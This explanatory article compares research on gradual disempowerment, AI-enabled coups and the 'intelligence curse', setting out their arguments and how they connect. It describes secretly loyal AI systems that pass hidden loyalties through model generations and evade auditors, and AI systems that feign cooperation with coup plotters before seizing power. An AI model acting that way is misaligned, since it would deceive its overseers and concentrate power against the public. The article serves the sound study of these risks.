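# Researchers and organizations concerned with both AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment

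## The two arguments and who made them

Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups are two ways most people could lose control over their societies as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over human work. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces them in each, without any coordinated seizure of power. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power over a state by relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters. They both belong to AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause catastrophes and how to prevent them. Two groups of researchers set out both ideas at length between January and April 2025.

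Until then, most work on losing control to AI had concerned AI takeover, in which a power-seeking AI (one that tries to gain control for itself) escapes human direction and ends up in charge. The usual explanation for a takeover is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the relevant people want. Some writers take those people to be the developers or users who instruct the system, and others take them to be humanity as a whole. The choice matters here because an AI that faithfully helps a general overthrow a parliament is aligned with the general but misaligned with nearly everyone else. Neither of the two newer arguments depends on a power-seeking AI.

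### Gradual disempowerment

Six researchers posted the earlier paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), in January 2025. They argued that small, steady improvements in AI could make humanity lose its influence as surely as a sudden takeover would. Jan Kulveit worked in the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas at Telic Research. Nora Ammann was at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds speculative science. Deger Turan was at the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus, David Krueger at the University of Montreal and its AI institute Mila, and David Duvenaud at the University of Toronto. In July the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading academic venue, published an eleven-page version by all six, *Position* (Kulveit,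 Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

The argument has six claims. It starts from the observation that large social systems such as markets and governments currently serve people fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues call these systems "aligned" because they mostly reward and produce things that people want. Most AI safety writing uses the word to describe software, but here it describes institutions. Nothing guarantees that these institutions will stay aligned.

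The second claim is that people steer institutions explicitly, when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions cannot run without human labor and thought. A state that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its population healthy and employable, whatever its rulers think of the population. An employer has to offer terms that somebody will accept. Implicit alignment is this tendency of economies, cultures and states to serve people because they depend on human work and cooperation. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

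This leads to the third claim, that if institutions come to rely less on human labor and thought, both kinds of steering weaken, and what the institutions produce may drift away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply this argument to three systems.

In the economy, people earn wages and spend them, and firms decide what to make based on that spending. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others for people to move into, whereas AI could compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. As wages shrink relative to the whole economy, ordinary people direct a smaller share of spending, and firms have less reason to make what those people want. Managers may also hand investment and purchasing decisions to AI, which would leave fewer humans involved in those decisions even when humans still own the money.

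Culture, in the broad sense of beliefs, norms, stories and art, has always depended on people to create it and pass it on. They dropped what they disliked, so a practice that ruined the people who held it had trouble spreading. AI can now write stories, choose which ones people see and keep lonely people company. Ideas could come to spread because they do well among AI systems, or because AI is good at spreading them, and the people who have to live by those ideas would be much less able to stop them.

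States need taxpayers, civil servants and soldiers, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies and runs its offices with AI has less need to listen to its citizens. The writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for the resulting loss of powerful actors' incentive to invest in people. Elections may continue on schedule but decide less.

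The fourth claim concerns institutions that already reward outcomes that harm people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. For example, a company may profit from holding people's attention whether or not they are later glad they spent the time. Better optimization makes that company richer and its customers worse off.

The fifth claim by Kulveit and colleagues is that the systems depend on one another, so trouble in one aggravates trouble in the rest. Wealth, for example, shapes policy and public opinion, which in turn shape who becomes wealthy. They therefore do not count on using one system to repair another. Voters might elect a government to tax AI profits and share out the proceeds, but a state that already depends on the AI industry is poorly suited to restraining it.

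The sixth claim is that if all these systems drift together, humans will probably end up disempowered, unable to command meaningful resources or influence what happens. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks toward zero, but their material lives may stay comfortable or even improve, because a small fraction of a vastly larger economy's output can support them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even what they need to live, because the systems around them use land, energy and other resources for other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues regard the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity or its long-term prospects.

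Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to plan it. A manager replaces staff with AI because it costs less and does the job better. A ministry automates its paperwork for the same reason, and anyone who holds out risks losing to a rival who adopts AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the driving force is the availability of machines that outcompete humans in almost every role, including companionship.

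### AI-enabled coups

Three months later, Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a report on takeovers that someone does plan, whether from the start or only later. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) asked how a small group, or even a single person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Tom Davidson was a senior research fellow at Forethought. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page lists earlier posts at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization, and at the British government's AI Security Institute. Rose Hadshar was a researcher at Forethought and had spent the previous three years on AI governance research under contract to Open Philanthropy and Blueprint Biosecurity, according to Forethought's *Rose Hadshar* page.

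Forethought lists Lukas Finnveden as a research affiliate, but in May 2025 he described himself as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. He and Davidson did most of the research while Open Philanthropy employed them, though the report does not represent the organization's views. By May 2026 Finnveden had moved to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

The argument rests on an account of why coups are hard, which Davidson gave at length to Daniel Filan in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP. In a military coup, officers use their troops to seize control suddenly. In an executive coup, the head of state removes the checks on their own power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. Drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, Davidson said that a military coup depends on managing expectations. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so most will side with whoever they expect to win.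 The plotters therefore capture a radio station and a few important buildings and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, most soldiers side with them, so a tenth of the army can be enough to carry out a coup.

But the plotters still need that tenth, and afterwards they need a functioning country. Davidson cited a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was so widespread. In the United States, he said, soldiers feel strongly bound to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to feel the same, which makes it very hard for a president to recruit them for anything illegal. Officials can also resign, refuse or talk to the press. Even dictators depend on other people, and this dependence spreads power through a society.

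Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offense, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They expect very many such systems, and cite an estimate that the largest AI company would have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second in 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matches the brain's efficiency, that is enough for between a million and ten billion AI workers, each able to work around the clock. They identify three ways this workforce raises the risk of a coup.

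**Singular loyalty** means that an AI workforce openly obeys one leader instead of the law or an institution. Developers can train AI systems to obey, whereas a leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of people. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a military, under pressure from a rival power, hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations. In another scenario, a popular president orders AI systems for the whole executive branch, demands that they put his directives first, and pushes the plan through despite resignations and press outcry.

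Leaders would want such systems for everyday reasons, even with no thought of a coup. The correct behavior is also hard to define, since a commander-in-chief has the authority to give orders, and courts and presidents sometimes disagree about what is legal. Davidson pointed out to Filan that militaries have never had autonomous drones check the legality of an order before carrying it out. If that default carries over to robot soldiers, a president would not need a brilliant strategy to stage a coup. The loyal machines would replace the soldiers and civil servants who might have refused, the workers whose strikes might have brought the new regime down, and eventually the allies who helped it into power.

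**Secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve the institution that runs it. As Davidson and colleagues use the term, a secretly loyal system would pursue its real master's interests flexibly, in situations nobody had scripted, which makes it more capable than a backdoor that triggers a fixed response to a rare input. They think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company who has already replaced much of the research staff with obedient AI. That executive could tell the AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until the military bought systems that carried it.

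This removes the need for conspirators. The executive doesn't have to let engineers in on the secret or win over officers, and the machines that replace soldiers are loyal from the start. Filan asked why arms manufacturers have never used their own weapons to take over a country. Davidson answered that the weapons need soldiers to operate them, and that several competing manufacturers would have to collude. Autonomous weapons remove the first obstacle, and a market in which one company's AI designs all the weapons would remove the second. A head of state seldom needs such secrecy, because he can openly claim that the machines ought to obey him. A company faces a higher technical hurdle. Davidson noted that a new testing method could expose the hidden loyalty years later, if anyone had kept a copy of the model.

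The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. A few executives or officials might cite security to keep the best systems for themselves, leaving everyone else with weaker ones. This could happen suddenly once AI automates AI research, because the leading developer would pull away from its rivals. A plotter could then use AI in place of the strategists, lawyers, hackers and weapons engineers they would otherwise have to hire and trust. Building a private army has always taken many people and a long time, so other people notice. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the AI of a single project could do more intellectual work on military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If the plotter also had automated factories, the army could be ready before anyone outside knew of it. The plotter could also use superior hacking skills to take over the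 robots the military already has.

Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers, singular and secret loyalty, worse. A president with the best strategic advice is better placed to get loyal robots into the army, and a chief executive with the best AI researchers can hide a loyalty that outside auditors lack the tools to find. A coup through either kind of loyalty has to wait until governments and armies are using AI, but exclusive access could allow a secret military build-out before then.

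### The arguments side by side

The post announcing the report *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares a coup with an AI takeover. Both begin when humanity develops superhuman AI. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned and power-seeking and seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup a small group controls the AI, which seizes power for the group. In gradual disempowerment, nobody seizes power at any point.

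A coup has identifiable leaders, whom Davidson and colleagues expect to be heads of AI projects, heads of state or military officials. In gradual disempowerment, more or less everyone takes part, including firms that automate, customers who prefer the cheaper product and officials who want their offices to work faster. There would be no single culprit, because the outcome would result from a great many people doing their jobs.

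The two arguments differ on intention, though a little less than they seem to. A coup is deliberate by the time it happens, but in the scenarios Davidson and colleagues find most plausible, the future coup leader at first wants only a moderate amount of power and goes further when the opportunity appears. The motive may be ambition, ideology, or a belief that leaving power with others would end in disaster. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how common such people are. Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome that almost nobody wants and that requires no such person.

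Events also move faster in the coup report's scenarios than in gradual disempowerment. A military coup can be over in a day, and the AI capabilities behind it could arrive over a short period if AI speeds up its own development. Executive coups take longer. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades before it turned authoritarian, and Davidson thinks people may agree only near the end of such a process that a coup has taken place. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence little by little as institutions adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to become effectively irreversible at some point, which people may not recognize when they reach it.

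The two also end differently. After a successful coup, a person or small group holds power and may never have to give it up, because AI can enforce their wishes indefinitely. If the coup takes place in the country that leads in AI, Davidson and colleagues think its leaders could go on to control the rest of the world. That would be extreme power concentration, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future, however they gained that power. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe the disempowerment of humanity as a whole. Companies, states and cultures continue to operate, perhaps more productively than ever, but people have no effective way to change what they do.

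## What each founding paper says about the other danger

Both arguments start from the fact that rulers need other people to carry out their orders, so each group also wrote about the other's subject, though they reached different conclusions. Kulveit and colleagues discussed soldiers, police and coups when they wrote about states. In their account of how democracies decay, Davidson and colleagues described governments that no longer depend on their citizens.

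### Soldiers and police who can refuse

Governments use force through people, who sometimes refuse. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd because a relative is in it, for example. Kulveit and colleagues count this possibility of refusal among the things that keep states in line with what their populations want. If AI takes over the work of the army, the police and the intelligence services, it may carry out orders that people would have refused. A government would lose this restraint even if it bought the systems for other reasons, such as reducing casualties or payroll.

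Davidson and colleagues make nearly the same observation to explain why coups are hard. They call people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. Their examples include corporate whistleblowers, soldiers who refused to join coups, and the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. These cases support their wider point that even dictators depend on other people, which spreads power through society.

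That is close to the idea of implicit alignment, but not quite the same. The coup report is about who can block whom, while the disempowerment paper is about whom institutions end up serving. If a dozen generals can each veto the president, power is somewhat dispersed, yet the state may still do nothing for its farmers. The disempowerment argument requires the state to depend on the population at large.

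The two papers also differ on when this dependence might be lost. Davidson and colleagues warn that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working after a coup. A general strike hurts a new regime because the regime needs trains and power stations to keep running. If AI workers can do those jobs, strikers lose their wages but do the regime little harm. In the disempowerment argument, people could lose the same leverage under a government they elected, long before anyone tries to seize power.

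### A coup as a check and as a harm

Kulveit and colleagues remark that the threat of an uprising or a coup restrains even autocrats. A ruler who lets people go hungry or stops paying the army gives somebody a reason to remove him, so he has a reason to do neither. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, treat a coup as the harm itself. They call a seizure of the state by a small group wholly illegitimate, whether the state is democratic or autocratic.

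The two papers describe different kinds of coup, so they don't contradict each other. The threat that restrains an autocrat comes from people whose support he needs and could lose. An AI-enabled coup is dangerous because the plotter needs hardly anyone's support. Replacing soldiers with obedient machines weakens the first threat, but it also creates the second.

Some of the coup report's historical cases support this reading. Davidson and colleagues note that 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small forces succeed only when the rest of the army stays out of it. Davidson and colleagues list reasons why it might, including fear of bloodshed, confusion about what is happening, and a belief that the coup is popular. Even a coup by ten people therefore depends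 on whether anyone else will defend the ruler. An autocrat whose robots obey only him no longer has to worry about this, so he can stay in power while being much less popular.

The ruler would have new people to fear, such as the executive whose company built the robots or an official who could hack them. That fear probably wouldn't help ordinary people much, because it gives him a reason to appease or remove a handful of specialists, whereas the older threat gave him some reason to worry about hungry crowds and unpaid conscripts. The threat of a coup never reliably protected the public, since officers who overthrow a bad ruler may govern just as badly. But it may be one of the few protections available to people who cannot vote a ruler out.

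The two papers agree about the mechanism, but a remedy for one danger can fail to prevent the other or even make it worse. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to take part in military coups. They say that their analysis of remedies is specific to democracies, though many of the principles apply more broadly. The restriction matters because in a dictatorship, the dictator writes the law, and an army of law-abiding machines would protect him from the kind of removal that Kulveit and colleagues think keeps autocrats in check. Even in a democracy, if citizens lose influence through a long series of lawful decisions, AI systems that follow the law will enforce the result.

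In one of the coup report's more speculative proposals, Davidson and colleagues suggest that a hard rule could bar fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, leaving only human soldiers to deal with any human insurrection at home. The rule is meant to prevent coups, but it would also help against gradual disempowerment by keeping people who can refuse orders between a government and its population. Davidson and colleagues also want employees of AI projects to keep their influence over development even after AI could replace them. Both ideas deliberately keep humans in roles that efficiency alone would no longer justify.

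### The route through democratic backsliding

The coup report comes closest to gradual disempowerment in its pages on backsliding, the step-by-step removal of checks that can end in an executive coup. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups have become less common in recent decades, while concern about backsliding has grown. Backsliding has happened in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland, all of which were fairly mature democracies.

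AI could make this more likely in several ways that involve no plot. It may put many people out of work, sharpen rivalry between countries, and start bitter new disputes, for instance over whether AI systems should have rights. Davidson and colleagues cite research that links such upheaval to both coups and backsliding. In a footnote, they add that they expect AI eventually to outperform people at virtually everything for less than it costs to keep a person alive. That would make people unemployable except where customers specifically want a human or regulation bans automation. This prospect is central to the disempowerment paper's argument, while the coup report treats it mostly as a source of turmoil.

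Davidson and colleagues also discuss the intelligence curse, arguing that citizens would be less able to resist a coup or backsliding if their government relied on revenue from AI projects. In support, they cite research finding that coups are more common in regimes that mix democratic and autocratic elements. A democracy that becomes less accountable may turn into such a regime, in which case gradual disempowerment would be an early stage on the way to a coup.

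AI would also let a state do more to its citizens under existing law, because governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labor, a leader could watch far more people and enforce the law selectively against opponents. Davidson and colleagues are especially worried about loyal AI systems replacing the staff of bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

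In the coup paper's illustrative scenario, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides with carefully targeted messages. He watches the population and takes selected opponents to court. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Eventually so few checks remain that he can dissolve the legislature without meaningful opposition. This is still a coup because one person directs it and benefits from it, but for most citizens, much of the loss of influence comes before he dissolves the legislature.

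### Drift that gives someone an opening

In a footnote to the coup report, Davidson and colleagues say that plausible plotters start with moderate aims, which already brings the two arguments closer on intention. In discussing remedies, they go further and suggest that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they happened to be in a position to succeed. A leader might first consider a coup after an AI adviser without safeguards pointed out that seizing power was the best way to achieve the leader's existing aims. Davidson and colleagues therefore hope to prevent most attempts by making sure that nobody drifts into such a position.

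The disempowerment paper describes one way this could happen. After years of automation that nobody intended as a step toward dictatorship, a president discovers that the institutions that would once have resisted a coup are full of AI systems that follow orders. Neither paper's argument depends on this combined scenario, but it is consistent with both. It also suggests that a society could become vulnerable to a coup well before anyone is planning one.

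Davidson and colleagues also mention a path that fits neither argument neatly, but they leave it out of their main analysis and don't judge how plausible it is. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI might keep growing faster than the rest of the economy until it controlled the vast majority of the country's resources and effectively became the government. It might do this without using violence or breaking a law. Because no one would seize power in the usual sense, this would look much like gradual disempowerment to everyone outside the company, even though a few identifiable people would end up in charge.

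In discussing the economy, Kulveit and colleagues observe that debate has focused on AI concentrating power in the hands of a few humans. Their own concern is that humans as a whole could lose influence, including over the systems that make some of them rich. They acknowledge the danger that became the subject of the coup report three months later, but treat it as the more familiar worry.

*Gradual Disempowerment* later states that the outcome it warns of requires no deliberate scheme or power grab by AI systems. This statement is only about AI systems, and it distinguishes the paper's concern from the older fear of a machine takeover. The paper's argument as a whole does support the broader claim that nobody has to seize power, but the statement doesn't deny that people might launch a coup while institutions are drifting.

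Davidson and colleagues argue that the risk of a coup exists whether or not humans succeed in aligning AI with a chosen goal. If alignment succeeds, the chosen goal may be one person's wishes. If it fails and nobody notices, someone may attempt a coup with AI systems that are only pretending to cooperate. That coup might work until the systems took power for themselves. Visible misalignment would offer some protection, because a plotter would be less likely to rely on obviously disobedient systems.

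When Kulveit and colleagues presented their paper on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter accepted that society serves people partly because it relies on their labor, but thought the process the paper describes was more likely to concentrate power in some humans, or in plainly misaligned AI, than to disempower everyone. A co-author replied that the team had not fully worked out in the paper how gradual disempowerment relates to the risk of a takeover, but found it interesting partly because it probably makes a takeover more likely.

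### Citations and thanks

The coup report cites Drago's essay "The Intelligence Curse" to support its point about governments living on AI revenue. It doesn't cite the disempowerment paper, which had been public for about three months when the report appeared. Timing alone doesn't explain the omission, since Davidson and colleagues cite at least two papers from March 2025. They may not have read the disempowerment paper, or they may have read it and found that Drago's shorter essay covered the one step they needed. The omission is therefore weak evidence of disagreement.

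The first version of Kulveit and colleagues' disempowerment paper came out before the report on AI-enabled coups and so could not have cited it. The report was out by the time of the conference version in July 2025, but that version's abstract still contrasted gradual disempowerment with abrupt takeovers and did not mention coups.

The acknowledgements show more contact than the references do. Kulveit and colleagues thank Carl Shulman and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who have both written for Forethought, as do Davidson and colleagues. Shulman had also written an earlier paper with Finnveden and Jess Riedel, arguing that advanced AI could keep a set of values or institutions in place indefinitely. The coup report relies on that paper for the claim that coup leaders might never have to give up power.

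Shared readers are a modest link, however. At least two people were in touch with both groups by April 2025, but the acknowledgements don't show what those two thought of either argument, or whether they ever told one group about the other's work. Davidson and colleagues thank 38 people by name, along with many unnamed reviewers. None of the six disempowerment authors is among those named, but the list includes Erica De Bruin and Taeko Hiroi, political scientists whose research on coups they cite. Davidson and colleagues thank their reviewers for comments and criticisms, and state that the report does not represent the reviewers' views.

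## The intelligence curse as a joint argument

Drago and Laine (2025) published their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* in the same month as the coup report. They warned that AI could disempower most of humanity gradually or suddenly, linking to both founding papers, and attributed both outcomes to the loss of ordinary incentives to invest in people.

The series reworks earlier essays by Drago and Laine. Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI able to replace labor would give societies less reason to care about people and would entrench whoever already held power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Drago's essay, which Davidson and colleagues cite, gave the series its name.

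### How people lose their leverage

The process begins in large white-collar firms, which hire many graduates each year and promote a few of them. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does any task 20 percent faster and 10 percent better than a junior employee, for $10,000 a year. Most firms would first hire fewer graduates, which saves money without layoffs, and then use a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse to cut the remaining junior staff. Better systems would replace middle managers and later senior ones, until only the top executives were left. In the most speculative version, some boards replace the executives too.

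Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement. They expect competition to drive it, and regulation, unions and skeptical investors to slow it in places. In an interview with Gus Docker for the Future of Life Institute, *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago guessed that manual jobs would instead last until capable robots arrived and then disappear quickly.

Automation also changes what money can buy. A rich investor can easily buy a factory but has trouble hiring talent. Talented people are scarce and hard to recognize, and the best often care more about their own projects than about his. AI workers would avoid these problems, since anyone who can pay for the computing power could copy the best one. People with money could then get results without having to find and attract human talent, while people without money would lose the usual ways of gaining influence,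 such as founding a company or making a discovery. Drago and Laine think politics might be among the least affected careers, because most voters will probably want a human in office.

The ranking of people by wealth could then stay the same indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response to Laine's earlier essay, explains that if everyone has roughly equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same rate of return, and nobody can catch up by working.

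The series takes its title from the next step in the argument. According to Drago and Laine, powerful actors such as states and corporations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening to revolt. Once AI produces most of the wealth, the financial reason goes away. Drago and Laine argue that a lasting preference for human workers wouldn't solve this. Parents may always want a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has little reason to pay for the school.

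Drago and Laine argue that companies could do without consumers by selling to one another and to governments, trading in land, energy, computing power and robots. Consumer businesses such as cafes would close, and data centers would multiply. The companies that supply the AI would collect a fee on nearly everything, and governments would come to depend on taxing them. People who own or command AI would therefore gain the influence that workers and consumers lost.

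### Rentier states and the exceptions

Drago and Laine model the intelligence curse on the resource curse, the tendency of countries with abundant natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Many of these countries are rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on their citizens. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The curse has many causes, including war and bad government. The one Drago and Laine stress is that a government can collect oil money without educating anyone beyond the few people who get the oil to port.

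AI could create a stronger version of the resource curse. Oil runs out, so a sensible oil state has some reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. AI keeps improving, so a state that depends on it may have less reason to do so. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials, whom AI and robots could replace. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies come to provide similar shares of revenue in other countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

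Norway escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen, and its people live very well. But when Norway discovered oil, it was already a stable democracy with little corruption, an effective civil service and working courts. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could build such institutions in time, and Drago told Docker that American institutions were not in that condition.

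Fear of revolt can also make a government share its wealth. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had long-ruling autocrats and had similar resource income per person. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, and the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog think the difference came from how much each ruling elite had to fear from its people.

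Drago and Laine don't expect that fear to survive advanced AI. Surveillance could detect nearly every serious threat, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. They call a state with these powers a "Despotic Leviathan", a term from a 2025 paper by Bullock, Hammond and Krier. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same loss when they discuss what restrains an autocrat. Because of this loss, Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for breaking the curse.

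### A worked example

An imaginary country, with invented numbers, shows how the incentive changes. Its government can spend $8 billion a year either on a health and education program that raises wages, and therefore wage taxes, by a tenth, or on power plants for data centers, which raise AI firms' tax payments by a tenth.

| Invented annual figures | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
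| Taxes on wages | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Taxes on AI firms | $20 billion | $190 billion |
| Total revenue | $120 billion | $200 billion |
| Extra revenue from the $8 billion health and education program | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Extra revenue from $8 billion of power plants | $2 billion | $19 billion |

Before automation, the health and education program earns the treasury a net $2 billion, and the power plants lose $6 billion. Afterward, the program loses $7 billion and the power plants earn $11 billion. The revenue the state would lose by neglecting its citizens falls from $10 billion a year to $1 billion, so a finance minister who cares about schoolchildren as much as before now has a reason to cut their schools.

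Bargaining power shifts in the same way. A strike by all workers, with the AI firms still running, would cost the government 83 percent of its revenue before automation and 5 percent after. If the AI firms threatened to move abroad, they would put 95 percent of revenue at risk, up from about 17 percent before automation.

The country is also richer, so the program takes up 4 percent of its revenue instead of nearly 7. It can more easily afford the program but no longer has a financial reason to fund it. Voters may still insist on the schools, which is why Drago and Laine strongly emphasize democratic institutions.

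### Coups and centralized projects

The series mentions seizures of power several times, usually in a sentence or two. The most direct discussion concerns armies of AI systems. A commander would no longer need large numbers of people to go along with an order, but software could enforce limits on who may order what, whereas human armies rely on custom. Drago and Laine say it is uncertain whether coups would become easier or harder overall. Davidson and colleagues are more worried, with some reason, because software limits offer little protection if the person who writes them is planning the coup.

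Drago and Laine say much more about centralized AI projects. They criticize the campaign group PauseAI for proposing a global body that could decide which models anyone may train, and Leopold Aschenbrenner for wanting to lock down the AI laboratories and bring development into a single national project. Either plan would give one authority control over a technology that might soon do most of the world's work. They compare this with Leninist theory, which promised that a temporary dictatorship would wither away, but Stalin inherited the strengthened state.

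They considered such plans politically infeasible in April 2025, but thought a catastrophe could change that, especially a terrorist attack that clearly relied on AI or a rogue AI system that killed many people. A frightened public might then hand over the kind of power that a coup plotter would have to seize. If the people in charge or their successors turned out to be corrupt, nobody could remove them. Drago told Docker that superintelligence aligned with one person, in the sense of obeying them, would make that person a dictator in practice unless they chose not to be one.

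Far more of the series is about the slow loss of influence. Drago and Laine's best case is a richer, more static Norway, in which people live comfortably but cannot change much. In a worse case, a permanent aristocracy of AI trillionaires rules everyone else. In the worst case, humanity dies out after a long period in which money and power flow toward AI and away from human welfare.

The series doesn't explain how the slow process might lead to a coup, but Drago did in the interview, which The Cognitive Revolution republished with a transcript as *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*. In his scenario, a graduate in 2030 cannot find a first job. Companies post record profits, but the government depends on income tax, so it runs short of money just as more people need help. By 2040 many people are out of work, a basic income has proved too small, and there is unrest. A few very powerful companies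 would prefer a government that left them alone. At that point, Drago said, someone could use the methods that Davidson's coup report describes.

This story joins the two arguments by putting economic disempowerment first and a seizure of power afterward. The series itself mainly explains conditions that favor both. Institutions neglect people who no longer bring in money, and a usurper has less to fear once people can no longer threaten their rulers. But Drago and Laine don't work out how a plotter would take control of an army or build a secret loyalty into its machines. They treat a coup as one way the curse could come about and rely on Davidson and colleagues for the details.

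Their account of gradual disempowerment also differs somewhat from that of Kulveit and colleagues. Drago and Laine expect humans to remain in charge of the powerful companies and states, at least for a while, so most people lose influence to a few others. That is closer to extreme power concentration, and Rose Hadshar later used the series in her account of that subject. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned that the few would lose control as well.

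The series' personal links are mostly with the disempowerment paper. David Duvenaud, one of that paper's six authors, reviewed drafts of the series. A footnote credits him and Liam Patell with suggesting a phrase for one of the series' aims, to prolong the time when powerful actors need people. The acknowledgements don't name any of the coup report's three authors.

### Preventing catastrophe while spreading AI

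Drago and Laine's remedy has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratize. To avert catastrophes, they want governments to fund crash programs for defensive technology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software. To diffuse AI, they want developers to build tools that make workers more productive, and eventually to align AI systems with individual users. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. To democratize institutions, they want campaign finance and anti-corruption reform, as well as faster courts and legislatures, because an executive branch that uses AI could otherwise act before anyone could check it. They also borrow an idea from Kulveit and colleagues, AI "digital advocates" that would tell policymakers what a population wants.

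Averting AI catastrophes is in tension with diffusing AI. If everyone has powerful AI, a few people will probably try to use it for something terrible. The obvious precaution is to restrict it to very few people, which Drago and Laine consider the most likely way to trigger the curse. They therefore want the defenses built first, or at least fast enough that nobody has a good argument for centralizing AI.

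Docker pressed Drago on this point. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall them. Drago hoped that researchers could make such models resistant to tampering. He pointed to work by Kyle O'Brien and others, who removed dangerous biological information from a model's training data and found that the model partly resisted later attempts to put it back. He conceded that society's safety would depend on how fast it could build defenses, but said the same was true of pandemics, which nobody can ban. He also thought his argument was compatible with everyone deciding not to build AI that replaces humans, though he doubted that such a decision was practical.

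The remedy would help against some coups more than others. Spreading AI widely would make it harder for one group to get exclusive access to the best systems, one of the dangers that Davidson and colleagues identify. It would do less about a president whose robot soldiers obey only him. Aligning AI with individual users could even make that danger worse, because the president is also a user. The coup report's proposal to train AI systems to follow the law is more useful against that kind of coup.

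### Objections and replies

When Drago and Laine announced *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, one commenter rejected the standard explanation of the resource curse. He argued that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. One of the two replied with research that traces the curse to where governments get their money, and noted that one of these works had nearly 5,000 citations. The citation count shows that the theory is influential, but it doesn't quite answer the commenter's objection. Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison because their resource incomes were similar but their rulers behaved in opposite ways. This suggests that resource money makes it possible for rulers to neglect their citizens, and that whether they do depends on politics.

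The same commenter thought that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to escape control and kill everyone, so there was little point in worrying about jobs. The author agreed that if a misaligned superintelligence (one that doesn't pursue what any human wants) killed everyone in 2027, neither gradual disempowerment nor a human coup would follow. But the author argued that if this didn't happen at once, both dangers would remain, and it would be foolish if nobody had worked on them.

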